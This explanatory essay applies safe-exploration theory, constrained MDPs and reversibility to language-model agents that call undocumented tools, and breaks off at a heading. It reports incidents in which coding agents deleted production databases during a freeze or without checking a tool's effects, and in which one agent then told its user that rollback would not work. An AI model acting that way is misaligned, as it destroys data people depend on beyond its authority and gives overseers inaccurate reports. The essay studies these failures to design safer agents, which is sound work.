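# Safe exploration theory and language-model agents that test unknown tools

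## Whether to call a tool whose effects are unknown

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. A learner often has to try an action to find out what it does, and some actions do damage that the learner cannot repair. The usual examples are robots, such as a helicopter that learns to fly by trial and error and may crash before it has learned much. Language models that act on computer systems through software tools now face the same problem, because a tool's description often leaves out what the tool will change.

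### Agents, tools and calls

An agent here is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading the responses. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or edits a row in a database. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool as a name, documentation, an optional list of parameters, and an executable function. To call a tool, the agent gives its name and a value for each argument. The system around the model then runs the function on those values and adds the result to the model's context.

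A language-model agent reads a tool's name, documentation and parameters, but usually not its code. It infers what a call will do from these and from what it learned in training about similar tools. If it can't tell from them what a call would change, the tool is unknown to that agent, and a call the agent makes mainly to find out is a test call.

Hallinan and colleagues call inadequate documentation pervasive in deployed systems and trace it to two sources. Some tools could be documented but haven't been, such as old company systems that run on unwritten knowledge. Others, such as search engines, behave in ways that even their makers cannot fully predict. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, which could help. But many tools lack usable labels, and *Small agents should know what their tools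 do* (2026) notes that the protocol's specification treats the labels as advisory.

The natural way to learn what an unknown tool does is to try it. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Lightweight Tool Probing* that documentation covers how to call a tool, "but only calling it shows what it returns." Hallinan and colleagues built a method on the same idea. An agent uses poorly documented tools, and a second model rewrites the documentation based on what happened. This method beat earlier ones by 18.6% on average. But the tools in these studies do things like fetch the weather, compute the area of a polygon, suggest a chess move or search a fixed collection of documents. A wrong call to one of them wastes some time, so we can't infer much from either result about a tool that writes to something other people depend on.

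### States, policies and beliefs

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another). The next state depends only on the present state and the action. For an agent that maintains customer data, the state would include the contents of the database, the actions would be the calls it can make, and the reward would reflect whether the records end up right. Because the agent sees only the responses to its calls and never the whole database, the task is more precisely a *partially observable* MDP. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) models tool calling this way, with two kinds of action, a text reply or a tool call, and a single reward at the end.

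A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. When the agent cannot see the state, the rule has to use the history instead. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines a policy this way, as a distribution over actions given everything that has happened so far. A language model fits this definition rather well, since it takes in the transcript and produces probabilities for what to write next. A rule such as "ask before calling anything with *delete* in its name" would be one small part of a policy.

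*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses "belief" to mean a probability distribution over the environment's possible transition probabilities, which describe how it responds to actions. This uncertainty matters with an unknown tool because an agent can know exactly what is in a table and still not know whether a call would overwrite it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which includes safe exploration among its research problems, defines exploration as taking actions that don't look best given current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. Every test call is exploration in this sense.

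### Why standard methods try everything

Under epsilon-greedy, the simplest exploration rule, an agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. If the agent has twenty tools and ε is 0.1, it has a 0.5% chance at each step of calling any particular tool at random. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one such call is about 63%, whatever the tool does.

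R-max, another standard method, explores more deliberately by adding a bonus to every action whose effects the agent doesn't yet know well, equal to the highest reward available anywhere. Not knowing what a tool does is then a reason to call it. According to Moldovan and Abbeel, most exploration methods rely on a similar bonus, which steers the agent towards whatever it has rarely visited.

Researchers have applied the approach to language models. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained only to complete tasks explore too little, acting on what they learned in training before they have looked around. The researchers listed checkpoints for each environment (places, objects and what can be done with them) and rewarded the agent for the fraction it discovered. This improved later performance in three simulated worlds of household chores, science experiments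 and crafting. Those worlds are suitable places for such a reward, but if the checkpoints for a company's live systems included finding out what each tool does, the same method would reward the agent for calling every tool.

How far the habit goes back to the theory is clearest in a result of Cohen and colleagues. They consider an agent with a guarantee that, in any environment a computer could simulate, it will eventually act as well as anyone could from the position it has then reached. Suppose such an agent gives up on some course of action after a hundred tries. There is a possible environment that has looked exactly the same so far but in which the next try brings maximal reward forever, and an agent that never tries again would break its guarantee there. So it has to try again, and again after that, without end. If each try carries even a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance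 of survival is about 37% after a hundred tries and under 1% after five hundred. They conclude that such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to, which they count as incapacitation. (The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to near-maximal reward forever.)

Deployed language models aren't guaranteed to learn to act optimally in every environment, so the theorem doesn't predict what they will do. It is better read as a warning about that goal. If achieving it requires trying everything, it is the wrong goal for an agent that can break things.

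The methods assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) identifies two forms of this assumption in reinforcement learning. Either no action has irreversible effects, or somebody resets the agent at the start of each episode, as with a new game of chess. The usual measure of success, average regret, also hides the assumption. Average regret is the gap per step between what the learner earned and what the best policy would have earned, and the goal is to shrink it to zero. A loss of 4,000 in the first minute, spread over a million later steps, comes to only 0.004 a step, so the learner still does well by this measure.

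Ergodicity is the property that every state can be reached from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that other authors present it as a harmless technical assumption, though it rarely holds in practice.

An agent with write access to live systems certainly can't assume by default that its actions can be undone. Payments go out, customers read emails, and the old contents of a table may survive only in a backup that the agent has no authority to restore. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), who include editing customer records among their examples, point out in *POLAR* that one irreversible call can undo hours of correct work and that later reasoning cannot repair the damage. Agents also have more tools that make changes than they used to. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public MCP tools by what they do and found that tools which directly change something outside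 the agent rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe whether agents then called the tools. Most of the tools that make changes support medium-stakes work such as editing files.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and all the volume-level backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, according to its founder Jeremy Crane, whose account appears in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where changes are tried out before they go live. It deleted the data with one call to the hosting company Railway. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*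 reports that the agent afterwards wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging and had not read Railway's documentation on the point. A model's explanation of its own behaviour after the event is weak evidence about what caused it. But if this explanation is roughly right, the agent made the call to get something done, not to explore, and relied on an assumption about the effects that it had not checked, so an agent that never explores for its own sake can still be unsafe.

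### The sync_records example

Suppose an agent has to correct a batch of customer records, and one of its tools, sync_records, is described only as "Syncs records." The tool might copy the shared customer table into the agent's working copy, which is harmless and saves work worth b = 40. Or it might overwrite the shared table with the working copy and erase whatever other people have entered in the meantime, a loss of L = 4,000. The agent assigns a probability of p = 0.02 to the destructive possibility. It can ask the tool's owner, which settles the question but reduces the payoff by c = 10, or do the whole job by hand, which has a value of 0. The units are arbitrary, but the loss is a hundred times the gain.

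| What the agent does | Outcome if the tool is harmless | Outcome if it is destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Calls sync_records straight away | +40 | −4,000 |
| Asks the owner, then calls only if it is harmless | +30 | −10 |
| Does the job by hand | 0 | 0 |

The 0.02 is the probability the agent assigns to sync_records being destructive, not the fraction of calls that go wrong. The agent's belief gives 98% to an MDP in which the call always refreshes the working copy and 2% to one in which it always overwrites the table. If the tool is destructive, the first call does the damage, and if it is harmless, even a thousand calls would do none.

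Knowing p is also of little use without knowing L. *CASEL* (2026), a proposal for deciding how much checking each action deserves, compares two actions that each have a 20% chance of error. The agent can easily retry the one that is a read-only search, but not the one that is an irreversible transfer.

### What the agent can do about it

Besides calling the tool, asking, or doing without it, the agent can read more about it or try it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment that someone can reset. The table omits these two options because neither is certain to reveal the tool's effects.

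Most of the formal ideas apply to the call itself. In a *constrained MDP*, the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost under a budget, so it may call sync_records if the expected harm fits the budget. Moldovan and Abbeel instead set a *safety level* δ, a minimum probability that the agent can return to where it started. Work on *reversibility* concerns whether the agent could undo the single call with the authority and records it already has. A *shield* is a component that blocks or replaces an action when it can no longer rule out a forbidden state, here an overwritten customer table. *Conditional value at risk* is the average over only the worst share of cases, say the worst 5%, which in this example includes the overwritten table.

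Theory about learners with a mentor addresses when an agent should ask for help and how often. It starts from the premise that an agent with nobody to ask can be in a hopeless position, because any untried action, in the words of Plaut and colleagues, "could lead to paradise or disaster". Whether an answer is worth asking for depends partly on the *value of information*, the gain in expected outcome from learning something before deciding.

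The value of information applies to reading about a tool as well as to calling it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. Reading helps only if the text exists and the agent can judge the tool from it, and a description such as "Syncs records." gives the agent very little to judge by.

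The sandbox corresponds to simulated exploration in reinforcement learning. Mao and colleagues have a model probe a set of tools once in a sandbox, before any task, and keep the raw responses for later use. This raised one model's score on a standard test of function calling from 41.75% to 49.75%. For sync_records, the sandbox would need a stand-in for the shared customer table, and the tool would have to behave the same way on the stand-in as on the real table.

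Safe exploration theory also covers the choice not to call the tool. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent which weighs exploration by its expected payoff may eventually stop exploring permanently, and they think this is reasonable. One of the three researchers recalls suspecting as a child that people might be able to fly if they jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

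Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, divide an agent's moves in a similar way: ask the user, search without changing anything, make a change that can be undone, or make one that cannot. They copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, ran each permitted kind of move from each copy, and let the same agent finish the task. Unauthorised irreversible actions followed in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs, whichever kind of move came first. The four figures cover different sets of decision points, so the comparison is rough, but one careful step may do little if the agent is no more careful in the steps that follow. Their scheme also assumes that someone has already sorted the tools into reversible and irreversible, but an agent looking at sync_records doesn't know which kind of change it would be making.

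Each of these ideas gives its guarantee or advice under certain assumptions, so we need to check whether an agent facing an unknown tool meets them. The agent has a name, a two-word description, a list of arguments, its general knowledge of software and a rough probability. It may not have a reset, and the response to a destructive call may not show that anything is missing. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter who lifts it barely off the ground and sets it down again, staying low enough that switching it off is safe. The novice can do this because height is visible and a small hop is much less dangerous than a long flight. It isn't obvious what the equivalent of a small hop would be for sync_records.

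## Constrained Markov decision processes and the limits of a harm budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets the agent run a risk, provided that the expected harm stays within a budget.

### A separate total for harm

An ordinary MDP has a single reward, so damage can enter it only as a negative number. A CMDP keeps the two apart. It adds a cost function c(s, a), which gives the harm that action a does in state s, and a budget d. The agent then looks for the policy that will

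maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

E is the average over everything random, including the agent's own choices, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this formulation as among the most popular ways to express safety in reinforcement learning, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward.

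If the gain of 40 counts as reward and the loss of 4,000 as harm, one call to sync_records has an expected reward of 39.2 and an expected harm of 80. Working by hand has zero expected reward and harm. With a harm budget of 50, the agent can't always call the tool. Its best policy is to call it with probability 50/80 = 0.625 and otherwise work by hand, which gives an expected reward of 24.5 and uses up the budget.

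An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. With a budget, the best permitted policy may instead be a random mix of deterministic ones. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, works through a similar two-state case and points out that an agent restricted to deterministic policies can lose as much as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for long-run average rewards and under a condition on how the states connect, that an agent with K budgets never has to randomise in more than K states, so an agent with one harm budget would have to randomise in at most one.

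Larger problems need a systematic method, and Altman's is a linear program. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) sets it out for long-run averages. Its unknowns are the fractions of time μ(s, a) that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The average reward and average cost are weighted sums of these fractions. The program maximizes the average reward subject to four constraints: no fraction is negative, the fractions add up to 1, the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, and the average cost stays within budget. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability equal to μ(s, a) divided by the sum of the fractions for all actions in that state.

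All this is fairly quick to compute if the agent knows the transition probabilities. The blog post proves that without random draws, even checking whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. It also says that randomisation is often "too hard to sell", because somebody has to account for the outcome. If a company lost its customer table because the agent drew a number below 0.625, it would be unlikely to accept that explanation.

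### The multiplier as a price on harm

Another way to solve a CMDP is to replace the budget with a penalty on harm. The agent maximises r − λc, where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the reward deducted for each unit of harm. The right λ for sync_records makes the call worth exactly as much as working by hand, so 39.2 − 80λ = 0 and λ = 0.49. This is also how much the expected reward would rise if d were raised from 50 to 51.

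Gains and losses in this example are in the same units, so an agent that maximised expected value would give harm a weight of 1. At that weight a call is worth −40.8, and the agent would never make it. An agent with a budget of 50 gives harm less than half that weight, which shows how lenient the budget is.

The result is stranger if the agent can also ask the owner, which has an expected payoff of 29.2 and does no harm. The optimal constrained policy still calls the tool with probability 0.625 and otherwise asks, for an expected reward of 35.45. Compared with always asking, this adds 6.25 to the expected reward and 50 to the expected harm. The formulation gives the agent no reason to prefer less harm once harm is under the limit, so the agent uses whatever budget it has if doing so increases reward.

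A trainer cannot replace the harm budget with a fixed multiplier on harm. At a multiplier of 0.49, the agent is indifferent between calling and not calling. It always calls if the multiplier is slightly lower and never calls if it is slightly higher, so no multiplier singles out a calling probability of 0.625. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives another case in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the optimal policy. Its remedy is to make the multiplier part of the state the agent sees and to keep adjusting it as the agent acts.

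### A thousand agents and one unknown fact

Suppose 1,000 companies run this agent, each with its own customer table but all with the same version of sync_records. Each agent calls the tool with probability 0.625, which keeps it within its budget. But the agents are all uncertain about the same fact, whether the tool is destructive. There is a 0.98 probability that it is harmless and nobody loses anything, and a 0.02 probability that it is destructive and about 625 companies lose records at once, for a total loss of about 2.5 million records.

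If 1,000 agents instead used 1,000 different tools, each with an independent 2% chance of being destructive, 12 or 13 companies would lose records on average, and hardly ever more than 25. The expected total is 50,000 in both cases, because expected costs add up the same way whether or not they are related. Under a limit on expected cost, scattered accidents and a rare mass loss are therefore equally acceptable.

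Independent random draws don't help when all the companies share the same danger. They only determine which 625 companies are harmed. Letting one agent test the tool first would reduce the harm far more. If the damage were visible, one company would lose records and the other 999 would know to avoid the tool, cutting the group's expected harm from 50,000 to 80. A CMDP for a single agent can't represent this plan because it covers only that agent's own costs.

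A related problem arises within a single agent, because its policy keeps to the budget only as judged before the draw. Once the draw has come up "call", the agent is about to do something with an expected harm of 80, which is over budget. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) describes a more general problem, in which a limit on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that breaks Bellman's principle of optimality. That principle says that the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Limits on each actual run don't have this drawback.

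### Other kinds of limit

A chance constraint limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. With sync_records, that probability is 0.02 times the probability of calling, so a 1% limit lets the agent call half the time and a 2% limit lets it always call. The constraint ignores the size of the loss, which causes trouble even if the limit applies to the whole group, with at most a 1% chance that any company loses records. Agents that randomize independently can then each call with a probability of only about 0.0007, but if they all follow one shared coin toss, all 1,000 can call on heads.

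According to Wachi and colleagues, chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so most researchers approximate them. One approximation limits the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approximation for robots. To allow a 1% chance of failure over 100 steps, the designer sets a cost of 0.9999 for each unsafe step and −0.0001 for each safe one. If the expected undiscounted total is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.01, and so is the chance of entering an unsafe state. A policy can meet the chance constraint and still exceed this limit, because a run that stays unsafe for fifty steps counts fifty times in the expected number but only once in the probability. For sync_records, this limit would be much stricter than the chance constraint,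 because an overwritten table stays overwritten and every later step counts as unsafe.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that a constraint on conditional value at risk caps the average loss over the worst share of cases. The size of the loss therefore counts. A constraint on the combined loss of the 1,000 companies would capture the mass loss, but a separate constraint on each agent misses the connection between the agents, just as the expected cost does.

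*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) instead limits each step separately, so staying below the limit at one step cannot offset exceeding it at another. If each action may have an expected harm of at most 50, the agent cannot call sync_records even once. But if the limit is 80, all 1,000 agents can call it every time.

The strictest approach limits the harm in every run. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give the agent a damage budget that it must stay within with probability 1, and have it track what remains. In their simplest example, the agent can go left, which earns reward but does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. The best policy goes left until the budget is gone and then goes right, which requires memory but no randomness. For each action, they also calculate the smallest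 remaining budget that makes it safe, assuming the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, and the best choices after that. *Saute RL* (2022), which also requires safety with probability 1, calls this requirement much stronger than a limit on average harm or on conditional value at risk.

| Limit on each agent | How often it may call sync_records | Companies that lose records, out of 1,000, if the tool is destructive |
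|---|---|---|
| Expected harm at most 50 | 62.5% of the time | about 625 |
| Chance of an overwrite at most 1% | half the time | about 500 |
| Chance of an overwrite at most 2% | always | 1,000 |
| Expected harm of each action at most 50 | never | 0 |
| Expected harm of each action at most 80 | always | 1,000 |
| Harm in every run below 4,000 | never | 0 |

In this example, each limit on a single agent either forbids the call or leaves a mass loss possible. Forbidding the call looks sensible here, but a strict per-run limit would also rule out almost every undocumented tool and quite a few documented ones, because an agent can seldom rule out a destructive effect entirely. Only a limit on the combined loss directly addresses the correlation, and someone overseeing all the agents would have to set and enforce it.

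### Staying within budget while learning

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the relevant probabilities and only has to plan. When it must learn them, it matters whether the budget applies only to its final policy or to every policy it follows while learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies the stricter requirement that a learner may perform badly for a while but must be safe in every episode. Many methods have weaker guarantees. They typically raise the penalty for harm when the agent exceeds the budget and lower it when the agent stays below it. Castellano and colleagues point out that such methods usually guarantee compliance only in the long run, with a possibly unlimited number of violations during training.

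In earlier methods with guarantees, the bound on total excess cost grew roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can, with high probability, avoid any excess if it starts with a policy it knows to be strictly under budget. The learner first follows that policy to collect data. It then adds a margin to every estimated cost, larger for actions it has rarely tried, and considers only policies that stay within budget under these raised estimates. Estimated rewards get a similar bonus, so the learner still favors less familiar actions among the permitted policies. If it knows only that a strictly safe policy exists, its total excess stays bounded but may not be zero.

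The agent with sync_records does have such a policy, since working by hand does no harm. Suppose it knows only that the harm from a call can't exceed 4,000. It can then call the tool with probability 50/4,000 = 0.0125 in each episode and stay within the budget even if the tool is certain to be destructive. According to Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, such learners can keep exploring aggressively because they have both a bound on the harm and a known amount of slack.

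Over 100 episodes, the agent has about a 72% chance of calling the tool at least once. This is a reasonable way to learn if someone restores the table after each episode. Otherwise, if the tool is destructive, the table will probably be gone by the end of the 100 episodes. Even then, the agent has committed no violation as the theorem defines it, because the definition depends on the expected cost of each episode's policy, not on what happens to the table.

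These guarantees therefore depend heavily on resets. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) group CMDP results by their assumptions. Some results assume that the agent knows the exact constraint in advance, and others that it knows a fully safe policy and is reset periodically. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) shows why prior knowledge is needed. Its agent doesn't know the safety function, so at the start it can't certify any state as safe and nothing would constrain its first action. The paper therefore assumes a set of safe starting states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023), a learner that doesn't know the costs will sometimes violate the constraints, so the paper limits the total violation.

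Provodin and colleagues need no resets, but they assume that the agent knows the cost function and can get from every state to every other. The agent in the example meets the first condition in a way, because it knows how bad an overwritten table would be, just not whether the call would overwrite one. It doesn't meet the second. Their algorithm plans with a randomly sampled guess about the environment, and when no policy fits the budget under that guess, the agent acts uniformly at random for a while. This would be alarming outside a simulation, because an agent with access to a company's systems would be calling its tools at random.

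### Two scores in training

The separation of harm from reward in constrained Markov decision processes is easier to apply to language models than the formal guarantees are. Developers can score an agent separately for usefulness and safety, then choose explicitly how much of one to trade for the other.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied how training an agent for safety affects its helpfulness, and vice versa. Plaut used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model imitates the tools' responses and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most tasks are legitimate requests that carry some risk, such as a request to increase a patient's metformin dose without saying by how much. Plaut ran 27 models on every task and paired up runs of the same task whose scores differed by at least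 2 points. Plaut then used these pairs to train four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. Some models trained only for safety or only for helpfulness, some for one and then the other, and some for the average of the two. Each model trained on half the tasks and was tested on the other half, with a different model as the judge.

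Before safety training, the open models typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering more information. In one run, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed the new metformin dose; after safety training, it asked the user. When helpfulness training followed safety training, an average of 84% of the safety gain remained, measured against models trained for helpfulness alone. When the order was reversed, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained. Across all the training arrangements, safer models were less helpful, and the relationship was roughly linear (R² = 0.77). Training on the average of both scores only produced another point on the same line.

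Training on the average treats a point of helpfulness as worth a point of safety. A constrained method would maximise helpfulness while keeping safety above a set level, but Plaut didn't test one. The trade-off doesn't seem to be inherent in the tasks. An agent that gathers information before acting typically scores 3 on both measures, and GPT-5.1 averaged 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. The trained models may not have learned this behaviour because there were far fewer training pairs for the combined score. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective, and the study covers only one benchmark and models far from the current best. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that training on a weighted sum is enough to produce behaviour that is both careful and useful.

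### Which calls to charge for

An operator with a harm budget also has to decide which calls count towards it. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on τ-bench, where they handle airline bookings and retail orders for simulated customers. It compared each run with a successful reference run and counted extra or missing calls as mismatches, separately for state-changing and read-only calls. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each state-changing mismatch multiplied the odds of success by 0.04, and each read-only mismatch by 0.81. An agent with a 75% chance of success would drop to about 11% after one state-changing mismatch, but only to about 71% after a read-only one. The pattern was weaker for GPT-5 and Qwen3.

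State-changing calls made up only 14% to 18% of the steps, so a budget could leave out most of what an agent does. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because success on τ-bench depends largely on whether the database ends up in the right state. An unnecessary change therefore almost guarantees failure, but an unnecessary search may have no effect on the result. The figures are also about failed tasks, and a person could fix many of those failures afterwards.

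Cuadron and colleagues use their finding to decide where to place a safeguard. It asks the user to confirm each state-changing call, or about one turn in six. A second model decides which calls change state. If it had to classify sync_records, it would have to rely on the same two-word description as the agent.

### The cost of an undocumented call

Budgets work well when calls have known prices. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an agent with a fixed budget chooses from a marketplace that lists each tool's price per call, so it can check whether it can afford a call before making it. An agent can't check a call to an undocumented tool against a harm budget in the same way, because the call's potential harm isn't listed.

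The expected harm of 80 for sync_records is the loss multiplied by the agent's own probability estimate of 0.02. If the estimate were 0.0125, the expected harm would be exactly 50 and the agent could always call the tool. If it were 0.05, the expected harm would be 200 and the agent could call it only a quarter of the time. How often the agent may call therefore depends heavily on a number it guessed from the words "Syncs records.", and a more optimistic guess allows more calls. If the agent that deleted the PocketOS database assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, it would have put the expected harm close to zero, and the call would have fitted within almost any budget.

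## Ergodicity and the probability of getting back

Using a harm budget requires an estimate of how much harm a call would do. Moldovan and Abbeel instead define safety by whether the agent could get back to where it began. An agent that can't estimate the harm of overwriting a table may still know something about the backups that could restore it.

### Going out and coming back

The agent starts in a *home state*, s₀, and explores by following an *outbound policy*, πₒ. At the *recall time*, T, it stops exploring and switches to a *return policy*, πᵣ, which serves only to get it back to s₀. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter that must land because its fuel is running low. They assume that recall has the same probability, 1 − γ, at each step, though a fixed deadline would also work.

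An outbound policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

E_β E_πₒ [ E_πᵣ [B] ] ≥ δ.

B is 1 if the agent returns to s₀ and 0 otherwise, so the innermost average is the probability of returning from the agent's state at recall. The middle average covers everything that may happen before recall. The outer average covers all the environments the agent might be in, weighted by its belief β. Among the δ-safe policies, the agent picks the one with the highest total of reward and exploration bonus. A safety level of δ = 1 is usually too strict, because bad luck nearly always has a tiny chance of breaking the system.

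Suppose the company backs up its customer table and a restore works half the time. If the agent calls sync_records, the chance that nothing needs restoring is 0.98, and the chance that the call overwrites the table and the restore recovers it is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The probability of getting back is 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. The agent may make the call if the required safety level is 0.98, but not if it is 0.995.

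Strictly speaking, the 0.995 requirement only rules out a policy that always calls the tool. An agent that tosses a coin and calls the tool on heads gets home with probability 0.995, which just meets the requirement. Moldovan and Abbeel also found that their optimal policies were usually random in this way, and that following them sometimes led to aimless wandering. Their agent instead takes whichever candidate action is best for getting home, which here means doing the job by hand.

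This safety test does not depend on the size of the loss. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that a test of this kind treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred vases alike. With a loss of 4,000, calling sync_records has an expected value of 0.98 × 40 − 0.01 × 4,000 = −0.8, so a safety level of 0.98 permits a call that loses slightly on average. It would also permit the call if the loss were 400,000. Whoever chooses δ therefore has to consider how large the loss could be.

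### Two meanings of "ergodic"

Moldovan and Abbeel use "ergodic" to mean that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under a belief that guarantees this, every policy is δ-safe for every δ, so a safety constraint rules out no policies.

Ergodicity also has a statistical meaning. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward process ergodic if the average over time in one endless run equals the average over many runs at one moment. In its example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. Averaged over many intact robots, a trip earns about 89 points by the direct route and 80 by the safe route. But if a robot always takes the direct route, someone will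 eventually destroy it. It then earns nothing more, so its average over an endless run is zero.

Over thirty trips, the safe route already has a higher expected total than the direct route, at 2,400 points compared with about 2,320. A planner that maximized only expected reward over thirty trips would therefore choose the safe route.

Rewards can be non-ergodic without any fatal event. In another example from Baumann and colleagues, a player repeatedly bets everything on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but after two rounds only one player in four is ahead, and in the long run almost every player's wealth falls close to zero.

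Rewards can also be ergodic when the agent can't undo its actions. Baumann and colleagues note that constant rewards are always ergodic. So if an agent earns the same reward for every batch of records it submits, whatever happens to the shared table, its rewards are ergodic even when nobody can restore the table. The two properties are still related. If a policy can take the agent from any state to any other and doesn't lock it into a fixed cycle, then in the long run its average reward over time matches the average across many runs. For a single call to an unknown tool, though, the property that matters is the agent's ability to get back.

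### Simpler definitions that fail

The δ-safety condition is awkward to work with because it applies to whole policies, requires one return plan for all the environments the agent considers possible, and keeps those environments separate. For each feature, Moldovan and Abbeel give a small counter-example showing what goes wrong without it.

The safety of a state or action can depend on the policy the agent follows, so the simpler approach of labeling each one safe or unsafe and avoiding the unsafe ones doesn't work in general. In the paper's example, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a state with no way out.

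As an example with tools, suppose that sync_records is destructive and that the database saves a copy of the customer table after every sync, keeping the latest seven. All seven copies are good at the start. Each call replaces the oldest good copy with a bad one, so a policy that calls the tool six times can still restore the table from the one good copy left. A seventh call removes that copy, and the table can no longer be restored.

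If the number of good copies is treated as part of the state, a rule could forbid the call when only one is left. The agent can follow this rule only if it can see the number, and an agent that has received the same "sync complete" seven times can't. Random damage is a problem even when the agent sees the full state. If each call has an independent 1% chance of ruining the table permanently, the chance of getting back is 98.01% after two calls and 97.03% after three. At δ = 0.98, the agent can therefore make two calls but not a third, even though each call carries the same risk.

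Backups can also expire while the agent does nothing. Replit, whose platform lets people build software with an AI agent, says on its *Data recovery* help page that customers can restore a live database to any point in the past 7 days on one plan and 28 days on others. On the 7-day plan, a bad sync that could be reversed on the seventh day may be permanent by the eighth, which is a good reason to include the recall time in the definition.

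Requiring only that a way back exists in every environment the agent considers possible also doesn't guarantee safety. In the counter-example, the agent considers two environments equally likely. Both have a route home, but the routes differ and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so leaving home is unsafe.

Suppose the database has two restore commands whose names don't show which is which. One restores the customer table. The other treats the overwritten table as the correct version and deletes the good copies, making the loss permanent. The agent considers each command equally likely to be the right one. Because one of them certainly works, the weaker condition puts the probability of getting back at 100%, but the agent's real chance is 50% whichever command it tries first. If this is why restores work only half the time in the sync_records example, the weaker condition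 would permit the call at δ = 0.995 and the proper one would forbid it.

Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told Jason Lemkin, the technology entrepreneur using it, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, but if the recovery had been up to the agent, the data might well have stayed lost.

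Merging all the possible environments into one average environment would also make planning much easier, but it can overstate the agent's chance of getting back. Suppose an undo function either always works or never works, with even odds. In the average environment, each attempt has an independent 50% chance, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. In reality, all ten succeed or all ten fail, so the chance is 50%. If the first attempt fails, the other nine will too, but an agent planning with the average environment would still give the second attempt a 50% chance. Treating the 1,000 companies that share one version of sync_records as 1,000 independent risks would be the same mistake.

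### Computing a safe policy

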